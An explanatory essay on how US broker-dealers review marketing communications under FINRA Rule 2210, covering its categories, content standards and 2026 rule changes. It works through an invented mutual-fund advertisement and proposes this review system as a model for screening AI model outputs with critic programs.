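# Compliance review of securities marketing as a template for screening AI outputs

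## What compliance review of securities marketing is, and what AI output screening is

In compliance review of securities marketing, investment firms check their brochures, websites, emails, videos and other messages to keep misleading claims from reaching investors. Much of this review is legally required in the United States. A firm that sells securities must usually have a qualified supervisor approve an advertisement to the general public before the firm uses it. For some products, the firm must also send the advertisement to a regulator, whose staff also review it. AI output screening is a newer, similar practice in which one program writes an answer and a second program checks it against a written standard.

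In both securities marketing review and AI output screening, a reviewer reads text that someone else produced and decides whether it breaks a rule. The hard cases are also alike, because a text can mislead by omitting or downplaying facts even when every sentence in it is true.

### The firms and their regulators

A broker buys and sells securities, such as stocks, bonds and fund shares, for customers, and a dealer trades them for its own account. Many firms do both, so they are usually called broker-dealers. An investment adviser earns fees for advice about securities, often by managing a client's portfolio. Some firms are registered as both broker-dealers and investment advisers.

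The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees the US securities markets. It regulates the larger investment advisers directly, while the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of the daily work of writing rules for broker-dealers, inspecting them and disciplining them. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that polices its own member firms under the SEC's oversight. Its rules generally need the SEC's approval. *Regulatory Notice 12-29* announced the SEC's approval of FINRA's current communications rules, which took effect in February 2013.

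Advisers registered with the SEC follow its marketing rule, which does not require a supervisor to approve each advertisement in advance. Broker-dealers follow FINRA's Rule 2210, which requires that approval for most retail material. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, complained to the SEC in *Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 2210* (2026) that, because the rules differ, clients of a firm with both registrations can receive different information about the same investment strategy, depending on which side of the firm sends it. The broker-dealer system is more useful to study here because it has both compulsory approval and an outside reader.

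That outside reader is FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department. According to FINRA's *Advertising Regulation*, staff analysts read the communications that firms file, either voluntarily or because Rule 2210 requires it. They answer every filing with a letter telling the firm what changes, if any, the material needs. In an egregious case they tell the firm to stop using it. In this filing review, the analysts see only material that a supervisor at the firm has already approved. The department also runs spot checks, in which it asks selected firms for material they would not normally have to file. A separate team examines communications that come up in investigations, complaints and referrals.

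### Three categories of communication

*2210. Communications with the Public*, the full text of FINRA's Rule 2210, divides written communications into three categories according to who receives them. "Written" includes anything electronic, as well as telephone sales scripts if staff use them with enough people.

| Category | Who receives it | Basic review duty |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A principal approves it before first use or filing, whichever comes first, with some exceptions |
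| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Principals review it under the firm's written procedures, which need not cover every item before it goes out |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm writes its own procedures for review by a principal; if some items go out unreviewed, it must train staff, document the training and follow up |

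A principal is a broker-dealer supervisor who is registered and qualified to approve communications. Pre-use approval is the principal's sign-off on a retail communication before its first use or filing.

Institutional investors include banks, insurance companies, government bodies, other broker-dealers and employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants. Anyone else is a retail investor, whether or not they have an account with the firm.

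For communications to retail investors, the number of recipients alone determines the category. If a broker emails 20 households a note recommending a bond fund, the note is correspondence. If the firm plans to send the same note to ten more households within the same 30 days, it is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it first. Until 2013 there were six categories, including advertisements, sales literature and reprints of independent articles, and the numerical limit in the definition of correspondence applied only to prospective customers.

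A firm may not use the institutional category for material if it has reason to believe that a recipient will pass it to retail investors. In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA says that the mere possibility of an email being forwarded is not such a reason. But once a firm learns that a recipient is forwarding material, it must treat later messages to that recipient as retail communications until it reasonably concludes that the forwarding has stopped.

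The category determines how much checking a message gets, but communications in all three categories must be fair and balanced and must not mislead. The requirement to approve all retail communications before use may change, because FINRA proposed in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) to let firms decide which ones need approval.

### Where the approving principal sits

Writers on corporate governance often describe a company's internal checks as three "lines". Financial firms were using the scheme by 2003, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, formally stated it in 2013. The institute revised the model in 2020 and published the current version in July 2026. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance officers, who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third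 line is internal audit, which reports to the board and gives an independent opinion on whether the other controls work.

Under the model, the marketing team writes a fund brochure, compliance advises on the rules, and audit periodically checks the whole process. The principal who approves the brochure is legally a supervisor, and supervision belongs to the management of the business, so the industry phrase "second-line review" fits that approval only loosely.

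FINRA treats supervision as part of managing the business. *1220. Registration Categories* defines a principal as someone actively engaged in managing the firm's investment banking or securities business, and lists supervision as an example of such management. Under *3110. Supervision*, an office that gives final approval to retail communications counts as an "office of supervisory jurisdiction", unless it approves only research reports. *Regulatory Notice 22-10* states that the duty to supervise rests with business management and that a chief compliance officer's role is in itself advisory.

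FINRA follows this division when it decides whom to charge. From 2018 to 2021, it brought nearly 440 enforcement actions over supervisory failures and charged chief compliance officers in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28, the compliance officer was also the firm's chief executive or president.

Firms often separate compliance from supervision less clearly than the law does. In many firms, the principals who approve marketing work in the compliance department or in a dedicated advertising review department. A compliance officer becomes a supervisor for this purpose when the firm assigns them the duty, whether in its written procedures or by an informal request. According to JD Supra's *FINRA Reminds CCOs About Potential Supervisory Liability*, the same people often hold both compliance and supervisory roles, especially in small firms with few staff. For example, the broker-dealer Independent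 Investment Bankers Corp. requires a principal's approval for any marketing document intended for more than 25 investors, and its compliance team checks even the documents that go only to institutions, according to its *Serious About Success*. The firm says a review usually takes an hour or less, but this is its own publicity and gives no figures on what the reviewers find.

The three lines model allows some of this mixing. The IIA explained in an earlier paper that the lines are roles and need not match departments, so one person may hold roles in both the first and the second. It also conceded that the second line is never fully independent of management. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the same core structure in the current version. The risk specialist Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the new definition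 of the second line is broad enough to include finance, information security and much of senior management, and he doubts that the model still changes any decision a board would make.

The reviewer's independence from the writer matters more in judging a review system than what the system is called. FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to have procedures that bar supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to the people they supervise, or having those people set their pay. A firm that is too small to comply must document why and show how its arrangement still provides proper supervision.

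The plainer term *second reader* avoids the argument about lines. It means any person or machine that checks a text someone else wrote or already approved. The principal is a second reader of the marketing team's draft, and the FINRA analyst is a second reader of what the principal approved.

### Screening the outputs of an AI model

In AI output screening, an *author model* writes a response, and a *critic* judges it. The critic can be another language model, which receives the response and the written standard and returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons. It can also be a classifier, a program trained on labeled examples that returns a score. Depending on the result, the system releases the response, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. If the critic is a classifier, the designers must choose the score at which it flags a response. A lower threshold catches more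 violations but also flags more acceptable responses.

Designers also choose when the critic reads answers. It can read every answer before release, much as a principal approves marketing before use, or read a sample afterward, which is closer to how firms review correspondence.

Broker-dealers have already begun to combine the two practices. Messages from a firm's chatbot can fall into any of Rule 2210's three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and the firm must supervise them accordingly. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. It is exploring the use of AI in its own reviews, and it accepts generative AI tools as part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. It sets no minimum accuracy for these tools, so a firm that wants to test a critic must first decide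 what to measure.

### Four measures of a reviewer

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 items, 50 contain a violation and 950 are compliant. A reviewer flags 59 items, of which 40 are real violations and 19 are false alarms. The firm holds back all 59 and releases the other 941, including the ten violations the reviewer missed.

| Measure | Definition | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real violations that the reviewer catches | 40 of 50, or 80% |
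| False alarm rate | Share of compliant items that the reviewer wrongly flags | 19 of 950, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are real violations | 40 of 59, or about 68% |
| Escape rate | Share of released items that still contain a violation | 10 of 941, or about 1.1% |

If the firm instead corrected the flagged items and released them too, the escape rate would be 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

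Precision and the escape rate depend heavily on how common violations are in the batch. If the same reviewer gets a cleaner batch, with five violations in 1,000 items, the same recall and false alarm rate mean catching four of the five and wrongly flagging about 20 compliant items. Precision drops to roughly 17%, so most flags are now wrong. The escape rate falls to about 0.1%, even though the reviewer is no better than before.

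A low escape rate is therefore weak evidence of a good reviewer. If only 11 of 1,000 drafts contained a violation, a firm could release all of them unread and still have an escape rate of 1.1%, the same as in the first batch.

The public record of securities marketing mostly covers escapes, such as violations that FINRA's analysts find in filed brochures after a principal let them through. The analysts miss violations too, so their count is incomplete. Calculating the principal's recall would also require the number of violations the principal caught, which Rule 2210 does not make firms record. The rule requires firms to keep each communication they used, the dates of use, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval, but it does not list drafts that a principal rejected or sent back. A firm could estimate its recall by placing known violations, called *seeded violations*,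 in the review queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

The question is therefore how well securities reviewers catch subtle violations, such as a brochure that reports a fund's return accurately but omits the risk an investor took to earn it. Anyone building a critic also has to decide which parts of the securities review system are worth reusing when the author is an AI model.

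## What makes a financial communication misleading, and which violations are hard to see

The content standards in Rule 2210(d) apply to the impression a communication leaves as well as to each sentence in it.

### The written standards

FINRA requires every communication to be fair and balanced, to rest on fair dealing and good faith, and to give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts. A firm may not omit a material fact or qualification if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

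The rule separately bans any claim that is false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading. A promissory claim sounds like a guarantee, such as "you will earn 6% a year." Firms may not imply that past performance will recur, and they may predict future performance only under narrow exceptions.

A firm may put information in a footnote only if readers can still understand the communication. It must also match the level of detail to the audience, so a page that is fair to pension fund managers may be unfair to retirees.

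Below these broad standards are specific ones that a reviewer can apply almost as a checklist:

- A retail communication that compares investments must disclose all material differences between them, including costs, safety, insurance and tax features.
- A firm that calls income tax-free must indicate which income taxes apply or do not apply, unless the income is free from all of them.
- A testimonial about investment advice or performance must carry a notice that it may not represent other customers' experience.
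- A mutual fund advertisement that quotes past performance must also give standardized returns, the maximum sales charge and the annual expense ratio. In print, these go in a prominent box.

Investment advisers work under a shorter list. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the release that adopted the marketing rule, sets out general prohibitions, and Private Funds CFO's *Seven no-no's in new SEC ad rule* counts seven. An adviser may not make untrue statements or misleading omissions of material fact, or make material factual claims without reason to believe it could substantiate them if the SEC asked. It may not include information likely to make readers infer something false about the adviser. It must treat risks fairly when it describes benefits, and it may not unfairly select which past advice, performance results or performance periods to present. The last prohibition covers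 anything else that is materially misleading.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires communications to be "fair, clear and not misleading." Under its detailed rules for retail material, a firm must not obscure important warnings, and the average member of the audience should be likely to understand the text. Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them to retail customers. Rule 2210 does not require this, so a US principal usually judges what readers will understand without testing the text on them.

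### Four kinds of violation

Violations of these standards fall into four kinds, which differ in what a reviewer must have at hand to notice them.

| Kind | What is wrong | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | The text lacks something that a specific rule requires | The list of required items, and knowledge of what triggers each one |
| Factual error | A figure or fact is wrong, and data would show it | The source data |
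| Misleading whole | Each sentence is true, but together they leave a false impression | The omitted facts, and a sense of how the audience will read the text |
| Product-terms error | The claim looks right and is false only under this product's terms | The product's legal documents, and the expertise to apply them |

The kinds can overlap. A comparison that omits a difference in safety breaks a specific rule, and it may also mislead as a whole.

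### A specimen advertisement

The following invented newspaper advertisement contains all four kinds. The product is a mutual fund that carries a sales charge and holds municipal bonds, which are loans to state and local governments.

1. The Quillmere Municipal Income Fund returned 5.8% in 2025.
2. The fund has made money in nine of the past ten years.
3. Over the same ten years, many savings accounts paid less than 1% a year.
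4. The fund's income is free from federal income tax, though state and local taxes may apply.
5. Past performance does not guarantee future results, and you could lose money.
6. Quillmere Distributors, Member FINRA.

**Line 1** gives the fund's return as 5.8%, but the fund's records show 4.8%. Both figures are equally plausible for a bond fund, so a reviewer cannot find the error from the advertisement alone, but can find it in seconds with the performance file. Rule 2210 requires firms to keep information about the source of any table, chart, graph or other illustration, but does not expressly require this for a figure in a sentence. A firm that wants its reviewers to catch such errors has to make writers attach the source.

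Because line 1 quotes performance, the advertisement also needs the box with standardized returns, the maximum sales charge and the expense ratio, but the box is missing. This omission is the easiest of the four violations to catch, and a simple program could look for the box. The reviewer still has to know when the box is required, since an advertisement without performance figures would not need it.

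**Lines 2 and 3** are both true, but together they give the impression that the fund was a steady, better-paying alternative to a savings account. The fund gained 2.5% in eight of the ten years and 4.8% in 2025, but it lost 22% in the remaining year. An investor who put in $10,000 at the start and held on would have ended with about $9,960, before any sales charge. A savings account paying only 0.5% a year would have turned the same $10,000 into about $10,500, normally protected by deposit insurance.

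A reviewer who checks each sentence against the data will pass both lines. To see the problem, the reviewer needs the yearly returns and has to think to ask how large the one loss was. The rule on comparisons helps somewhat, because line 3 leaves out safety, insurance and changes in the value of the investment. FINRA objected to similar comparisons, between crypto assets and cash or stocks, in its sweep of firms' crypto marketing. But line 2 would mislead even without the comparison in line 3, and no specific rule requires a firm that counts its winning years to state the size of its losses.

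**Line 4** contains a product-terms error. The fund's prospectus, the legal document that describes it to investors, allows the fund to hold up to 20% of its assets in taxable bonds. The fund does hold some, so part of its income is taxable. The line satisfies the rule on tax wording because it names the taxes that do and do not apply. It also matches what most people know about municipal bonds, so a competent generalist could easily approve it. To catch the error, a reviewer needs the prospectus and the fund's current holdings, and must understand how the two affect an investor's tax bill.

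**Line 5** is a standard, accurate warning. It does not correct line 2, because a reader can accept that the fund might lose money someday and still believe that it earned a good return over the past decade. Adding the missing box would help more, because it would show an average annual return of slightly below zero over ten years, directly under the claim that the fund had made money in nine of them. Rewriting line 2 to give the size of the loss would be better still.

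The specimen also shows why an overall recall figure can overstate how well a reviewer detects violations. If a firm seeds its queue only with advertisements that lack the box, a reviewer could catch every one and still approve lines 2, 3 and 4 each time. The firm needs to measure recall separately for each kind of violation.

### Whether disclaimers correct a misleading impression

Reviewers often deal with a doubtful claim by adding a disclaimer. Experiments suggest that standard disclaimers do little to change what readers believe.

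In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha showed people advertisements for a mutual fund with high past returns and varied the disclaimer. The SEC requires a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results and that investors could lose money. Compared with no warning, it had no detectable effect on people's willingness to invest or the returns they expected. A stronger warning, that high past returns generally do not persist, looked much more effective.

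The standard warning says only that high returns may not continue, which most readers already know. Readers infer from the advertisement that a fund with high past returns will probably do well again, and the stronger statement contradicts this.

Later work on fund choice also found that the content of the message matters. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture* (2019), Philip Newall and Kathryn Parker compared the standard warning with a statement that some people invest based on past performance but that low-fee funds have the best future results. Their statement, which gave readers something else to base the choice on, did more to steer people toward cheaper funds.

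The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in general, reached a similar view of testimonials. In its 2009 guides on endorsements, it described testing advertisements that clearly and prominently stated "Results not typical" and others with a stronger disclaimer telling readers they were unlikely to have similar results. Neither disclaimer adequately reduced the impression that the customers' results were representative. Those advertisements were not for securities, but Rule 2210 relies on a similar notice for investment testimonials.

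These studies measured beliefs and hypothetical choices, mostly after one look at an advertisement, so they do not show how much money investors lose because of weak disclaimers. They do give reason to doubt the common assumption in review that a standard disclaimer fixes a risky claim. A safer method is to read the claim without its disclaimer, write down what an ordinary reader would conclude, and then check whether the disclaimer contradicts that conclusion. By this test, line 5 of the specimen does not correct lines 2 and 3. The same method would suit an automated critic, which could otherwise learn to reward text just for including a disclaimer.

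### The 2026 change on projections and targeted returns

The standard also changes. Rule 2210 has long banned firms from predicting or projecting performance, with three exceptions: illustrations of mathematical principles, certain investment analysis tools, and price targets in research reports. FINRA also applied the ban to targeted returns. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, points out the oddity that an analyst could publish a guess at what a stock would be worth, but a broker-dealer usually could not tell investors that a strategy aimed to earn 8% a year.

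On October 15, 2026, the SEC approved a fourth exception, which covers projected performance (estimates based on past data and assumptions) and targeted returns (goals). Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, traces the idea to a February 2017 FINRA notice. In July 2024, SEC staff approved a 2023 version limited to specified sophisticated investors, but the commission suspended that approval within days. FINRA filed a broader version in February 2026 and loosened it in June.

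Under the approved text, a firm that uses a projection or targeted return must meet three conditions:

1. It must have written policies, and follow them, that are reasonably designed to make each such communication relevant to the finances and investment goals its intended readers probably have.
2. It must give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figure, and the risks and limitations of relying on it.
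3. It must keep records of the figure's source.

The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*. Until then, a principal must reject many projections that could be acceptable afterward, so anyone building an automated critic has to give it the version of the standard in force on the day of use.

Even after February, whether a projection is allowed will often depend on its audience. In its response to public comments, FINRA (2026) said that firms generally could not send projections to a mass retail audience, because a firm cannot form an expectation about such an audience's finances or goals. It also declined to limit projections to institutions. If Quillmere added "the fund aims to return 6% a year" to its newspaper advertisement, the line would generally still be a violation. The same sentence in a letter to a carefully chosen group of wealthy, experienced investors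 might comply. A reviewer who sees the text without the distribution list cannot tell the two cases apart.

Many broker-dealers pass on figures that a fund sponsor has calculated. FINRA does not generally expect them to verify every assumption behind those figures, but they should still judge the source, check that the information they have supports the figures, and make sure the presentation meets the content standards.

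Supporters argue that the old ban kept useful information from investors. SIFMA told the SEC that projections, with proper preparation and disclosure, show investors possible outcomes and help them compare options. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade body, said in a March letter that such figures can help people understand volatility and compound returns and plan for goals such as retirement, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Backs FINRA Proposal Permitting Projections in Marketing to Retail Investors*. In July, the ICI (2026) urged prompt adoption of the loosened version.

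Supporters also want the same rules for brokers and advisers. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Urges FINRA to Harmonize Rule 2210 with Marketing Rule* (2026) says that closer alignment would reduce investors' confusion and firms' compliance costs. The association wanted FINRA to go further and allow backtested performance, which shows how a strategy would have done in the past, but FINRA left that out. The two sets of rules still differ, and Almazora notes that disclosures that satisfy the marketing rule will not automatically satisfy Rule 2210.

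Investor advocates and state regulators objected that the change exposes ordinary investors to figures they may trust too much. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, said it could not support the proposal without two more protections. Firms' policies would have to ensure that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise and resources to understand them, and retail investors would receive projections only alongside a recommendation, which triggers a separate duty to act in the customer's best interest. FINRA replied that the content standards protect investors even without a recommendation. It said it intends projections to go only to people with the expertise and resources to analyze them, but it did not write that test into the rule.

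The sharpest dispute was over the requirements FINRA removed in June. The February version required a firm to have a reasonable basis for its criteria and assumptions, keep records supporting that basis, and disclose whether the figure was net of fees and why actual results might differ. Firms had complained that they often lacked the data behind other companies' projections, and that the requirements were burdensome or redundant. FINRA agreed that its general standards already covered these requirements. It said that it could not identify a case in which a projection without a reasonable basis would comply with its rules, and that the specific disclosures might be too narrow.

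PIABA (2026), a bar association of lawyers who represent investors, replied that stating these requirements expressly adds no burden if the general standards already impose them, and that investors need the express requirements if the standards do not. The association also noted that Rule 2210 expressly requires a reasonable basis for price targets and recommendations, even though the general standards apply to those too. It warned that without records of the underlying assumptions, regulators and investors could not test whether a failed projection had been fair.

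PIABA's argument is strong from a reviewer's point of view, even if FINRA is right about the law. Suppose a firm advertises a target of 8% a year before fees, and fees take 1.5 percentage points. Over ten years, $10,000 would grow to about $21,600 at the advertised rate but only about $18,800 after fees. Under the February version, a reviewer could have caught the omission by checking for a required fee statement. Under the approved text, the reviewer has to notice that the figure is gross, work out that the difference matters to this audience, and conclude that leaving out the fees makes the communication misleading. The omission may still be a violation, but it is now one of the hardest kinds to catch instead of the easiest.

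## Deciding which communications are reviewed before use

A firm first has to decide whether a principal needs to review an advertisement. Mistakes here are serious because a wrongly sorted advertisement can reach investors before a second person has read it.

### Exceptions to pre-use approval

Under two exceptions in FINRA's rule, much retail material does not need a principal's approval before use. One covers posts on an "online interactive electronic forum", such as status updates on social media. The other covers items that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms supervise both kinds as they would correspondence, so they may check some of the material afterward instead of approving each item.

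Examples of non-promotional material in FINRA's FAQ include a summary of the day's markets, a factual explanation of how retirement accounts work, and a notice telling members of an employer's retirement plan that one fund will replace another. The notice becomes promotional if the firm adds a headline promoting the new fund, or performance figures that retirement law does not require.

Someone has to read the notice to spot that headline, and that person may have written it. The exception also depends on an item's purpose, not its accuracy. Suppose Quillmere, the firm in the specimen advertisement, posts a general article saying that income from municipal bond funds is free from federal income tax. The article makes much the same mistake as line 4 of the advertisement, but no principal has to approve it because it recommends nothing and does not mention Quillmere's own fund.

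### What firms must file, and when

Some retail communications must also go to FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department. The timing depends on the firm and the product.

| Deadline | What the firm files |
|---|---|
| At least 10 business days before first use | In a new firm's first year, anything it distributes widely, such as pages on a public website |
| At least 10 business days before first use | Fund material with performance rankings that the firm or its affiliates devised, or with performance comparisons between funds; material on security futures, which are futures contracts on single stocks or narrow stock indexes |
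| Within 10 business days of first use | Most other material promoting particular mutual funds, exchange-traded funds or variable insurance products; material on publicly registered structured products, whose returns depend on another asset such as an index |

Firms do not have to file interactive posts, non-promotional items, or new versions of filed communications that have no material changes. They can also update the statistics in a filed template without refiling it. If a firm files an exempt item voluntarily, a principal must approve it first.

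Quillmere's newspaper advertisement promotes a particular mutual fund, so a principal must approve it before use and the firm must file it within 10 business days afterward. The comparison with savings accounts does not trigger the earlier deadline, because a savings account is not a fund.

Firms usually file after first use, so filing seldom stops a misleading item from going out. From 2023 through 2025, FINRA reviewed 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file, and firms filed only 4,501 of them, about 2.5%, before first use. In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review material filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. A firm that files on the last permitted day could therefore use a misleading brochure for about five weeks before FINRA objects. Until then, the principal's approval is the only compulsory check.

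### The line between static and interactive content

Interactive forums are excepted because a principal cannot approve a conversation before it happens, as they can a seminar script. FINRA's older rules treated participation in an online forum as a public appearance, like speaking at an event, and did not require advance approval. The current rule classifies forum posts as retail communications but keeps the exception.

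FINRA separates static content from interactive content. Static content, such as a broker's profile page, usually stays up for a long time and lacks the immediacy of a live conversation. Interactive content, such as a broker's answer to a follower's question, usually appears in real time as part of a dialogue. The distinction affects inspections. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists firms' failures to approve influencers' static posts in advance separately from their failures to supervise influencers' interactive posts.

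Many posts now look both static and interactive. A video on a broker's page looks static because only the broker can change it, but it also looks interactive because viewers can comment on it and share it at once. FINRA concedes that the distinction has become hard to apply and doubts that it reflects risk. A "finfluencer", someone who promotes investments to a social media following, may lack qualifications or have a conflict of interest whether or not the post is static.

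### Chatbots and other AI-generated text

Firms route AI-generated text the same way as other communications and are responsible for it. A chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories. If it explains a bond fund to one customer, the explanation looks like correspondence. If the firm programs it to give the same paragraph to everyone who asks, that paragraph may soon reach more than 25 retail investors and become a retail communication. An answer that goes only to a bank's investment staff would be an institutional communication.

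Classification is harder when a language model words each answer differently. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about the same fund within a month and receive the same misleading claim in 1,000 different wordings. The firm might count these as 1,000 pieces of correspondence or as one retail communication, though the risk to investors is the same either way. FINRA's FAQ does not specify how similar two answers must be to count as one communication.

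Pre-use approval is also hard to apply to a system that writes its answers on demand. A principal can approve fixed answers or templates in advance, but a customer would have to wait while the principal reviewed a newly generated answer. And the firm often cannot tell whether an answer will contain a recommendation until the model has written it.

### FINRA's proposal to end universal pre-use approval

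On July 9, 2026, FINRA proposed in Notice 26-14 to let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize the review of broker-dealer communications.

Under the proposal, a firm would have to write procedures that suit its business, size and structure and are reasonably designed to ensure that its retail communications meet the content standards. If it did not review everything before use, it would also have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, monitor whether staff follow them and deal with lapses. Every firm would have to keep evidence that it had followed its procedures and show it to FINRA on request. These duties closely resemble the current ones for institutional communications.

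FINRA lists eight factors that firms should consider when they sort retail communications by risk:

1. The nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to contribute and people who endorse it.
3. Whether it makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes the firm's products or services.
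4. Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company.
5. Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or person.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the method of distribution.
8. Any history of problems with the firm's or its staff's communications about particular products, services or methods.

The list is open-ended, and FINRA sets no weights or cutoffs. Two firms could sort the same brochure differently and both comply. A firm could also keep approving everything in advance, but retail research reports would still need approval before use whatever the firm chose.

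A single flexible standard would cover all retail communications, replacing the exceptions for interactive and non-promotional material. Some material could then get more review than it does now. For example, a firm might decide that a principal must approve a paid influencer's interactive posts about a complex product, although the current rule exempts them.

FINRA mainly argues that uniform approval makes principals spend time on low-risk items that they could spend on risky ones. It adds that AI systems can produce communications too quickly and in too great a volume for the requirement to be easily applied, and that firms struggle to tell which standard covers a given AI-generated item. Commenters had also told FINRA that requiring human sign-off makes little sense for firms that use AI extensively for review.

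The proposal would also change the filing deadlines. A new firm's year of advance filing would start with its first filing instead of the date its membership takes effect. About 60% of firms that filed in their first year had waited at least 91 business days to begin, which used up much of the period. Fund rankings and comparisons, which are now filed before use, would instead be filed within 10 business days of first use. FINRA admits that this could let investors act on misleading information before its staff catch it, but considers the risk low.

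It also says that the new approval approach may reduce oversight of some communications. It predicts no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards would stay the same and firms would remain responsible for meeting them. But its economic assessment doesn't estimate how many violations principals now stop before use, so it can't show how many more would get through if principals reviewed fewer communications. It does report that FINRA's analysts found problems principals had missed in 10% of the material filed after first use.

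### The debate over the proposal

The industry had been asking for changes to Rule 2210 before FINRA made its proposal. In *Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), a letter on modernizing FINRA's workplace rules, the trade association SIFMA asked for a version of the rule that makes better use of current technology, and gave simpler electronic disclosures as one example.

Some support for Notice 26-14 comes from people who do this work. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* is by a senior advertising supervision principal at the broker-dealer Osaic. In Mannello's experience, the current rule often demands the same level of review for communications that pose very different risks. A risk-based rule would let reviewers concentrate on recommendations, performance claims and complex products. The letter is direct testimony about how principals spend their time, but it gives no figures on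 what they find in the communications they would stop reading.

Collins, who also broadly supports the change, asks whether a firm must review every podcast, video or AI-generated post from a prolific broker to decide how risky it is, or may rely on a sample. Reviewing everything would give up much of the saving, but with sampling the firm would be guessing the risk of items nobody has reviewed. Collins asks FINRA to explain what would make a sampling program adequate and to give worked examples of acceptable supervision.

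ICFDT (2026), a body that issues credentials to derivatives professionals, favors the new standard but thinks the factor on the preparer's qualifications is unworkable as written. It argues that a supervisor can assess the other seven factors from the communication, the product or the firm's records, but often has only a contributor's own word about their expertise. It expects firms to copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it. ICFDT suggests giving more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. It acknowledges that it would benefit from such a rule, but the problem it identifies is real.

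For AI-generated text, ICFDT recommends that firms apply this factor to the person who validated the output or supervised its validation, and that they record who that was. Otherwise, it says, firms will assess whoever ran the AI tool.

A more radical view comes from Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, a letter that the author, a data scientist who works on financial models, wrote in a personal capacity. Gupta argues that firms should supervise the model instead of the message. When a model drafts 10,000 communications, reviewing any one of them is "theater". Gupta borrows four controls from the way banks manage their financial models:

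- Before using a system, the firm tests it against the violations that Rule 2210 prohibits, such as omitted risks and misleading performance claims.
- The firm then monitors live output for the same failures, with set thresholds for raising an alarm.
- People review high-risk items, and the firm samples the rest.
- Staff independent of the business that uses the system assess it, and document its known weaknesses for examiners.

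Testing the whole system can reveal errors that the model makes repeatedly more readily than checking single messages can. But it only measures the failures that the testers thought to include. Gupta's own plan still sends performance claims and complex products to a person, so it does not solve the routing problem.

These four letters back the basic idea, but opponents could adapt PIABA's objection to dropping express requirements from the projections rule. An examiner can quickly check whether a firm has a dated approval by a named principal. But whether a firm's risk-based procedures were reasonably designed is a matter of judgment, and the question may come up only after investors have lost money.

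Comments closed on September 11, 2026. As of early December, FINRA appears not to have revised the proposal or filed it with the SEC, so universal pre-use approval, with its exceptions, still applies. The SEC approval that Almazora reported in October covered only projections and targeted returns, and came about eight months after that change was filed.

### Why the SEC did not require pre-use review for advisers

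In November 2019, the SEC proposed a similar requirement for investment advisers, under which a designated employee would review and approve most of an adviser's advertisements before use. The main exceptions were live broadcasts and messages to a single person or household. The SEC dropped the requirement from the final marketing rule, which it adopted in December 2020.

Many commenters had objected that requiring review before use would be costly and slow, especially for small advisers with few employees. The SEC decided to rely instead on its existing compliance rule, which requires advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations and lets each firm fit its controls to its own advertising. In the release adopting the marketing rule, the SEC said these policies should include objective and testable ways of preventing violations, such as reviewing advertisements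 before use, reviewing risk-based samples or approving templates in advance.

FINRA's proposal would bring broker-dealers close to this arrangement, but advisers' experience does not show whether it protects investors equally well. Advisers do not routinely file their advertisements with an outside reviewer, so there is no count of the violations their own reviews missed to compare with FINRA's.

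The SEC penalizes advisers for lacking the procedures it requires. In 2024, according to Almazora, it fined five firms that had advertised hypothetical performance without adopting policies on who should see it. Broker-dealers will soon similarly have to decide who should see projections. Andrew Mount, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told Almazora that firms with an advisory business can reuse their existing audience definitions, while other broker-dealers will have to develop them for the first time.

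### Applying the risk factors to AI outputs

A company that screens an AI model's answers faces the same routing problem if it cannot thoroughly review each one. Software can observe counterparts to most of FINRA's factors, though often not from the answer alone.

| FINRA's factor | Counterpart for an AI answer | Can the system observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product and familiarity | Topic, and the author model's test results on it | Topic usually; test results only if someone has run the tests |
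| Preparer's qualifications | Model version, instructions and sources used; the person who validated the system | From logs and records, not from the text |
| Recommendation or promotion | Advice to buy, sell, hold or choose something | Usually, but implied advice is harder |
| Affiliate or third party | A product from a company with a business tie to the operator | Yes, with an up-to-date list of those ties |
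| Tailoring | Use of the customer's age, income, holdings or goals | Yes, if the router sees the whole conversation |
| Performance data | Returns, rankings and comparisons | Mostly; explicit figures are the easiest signal |
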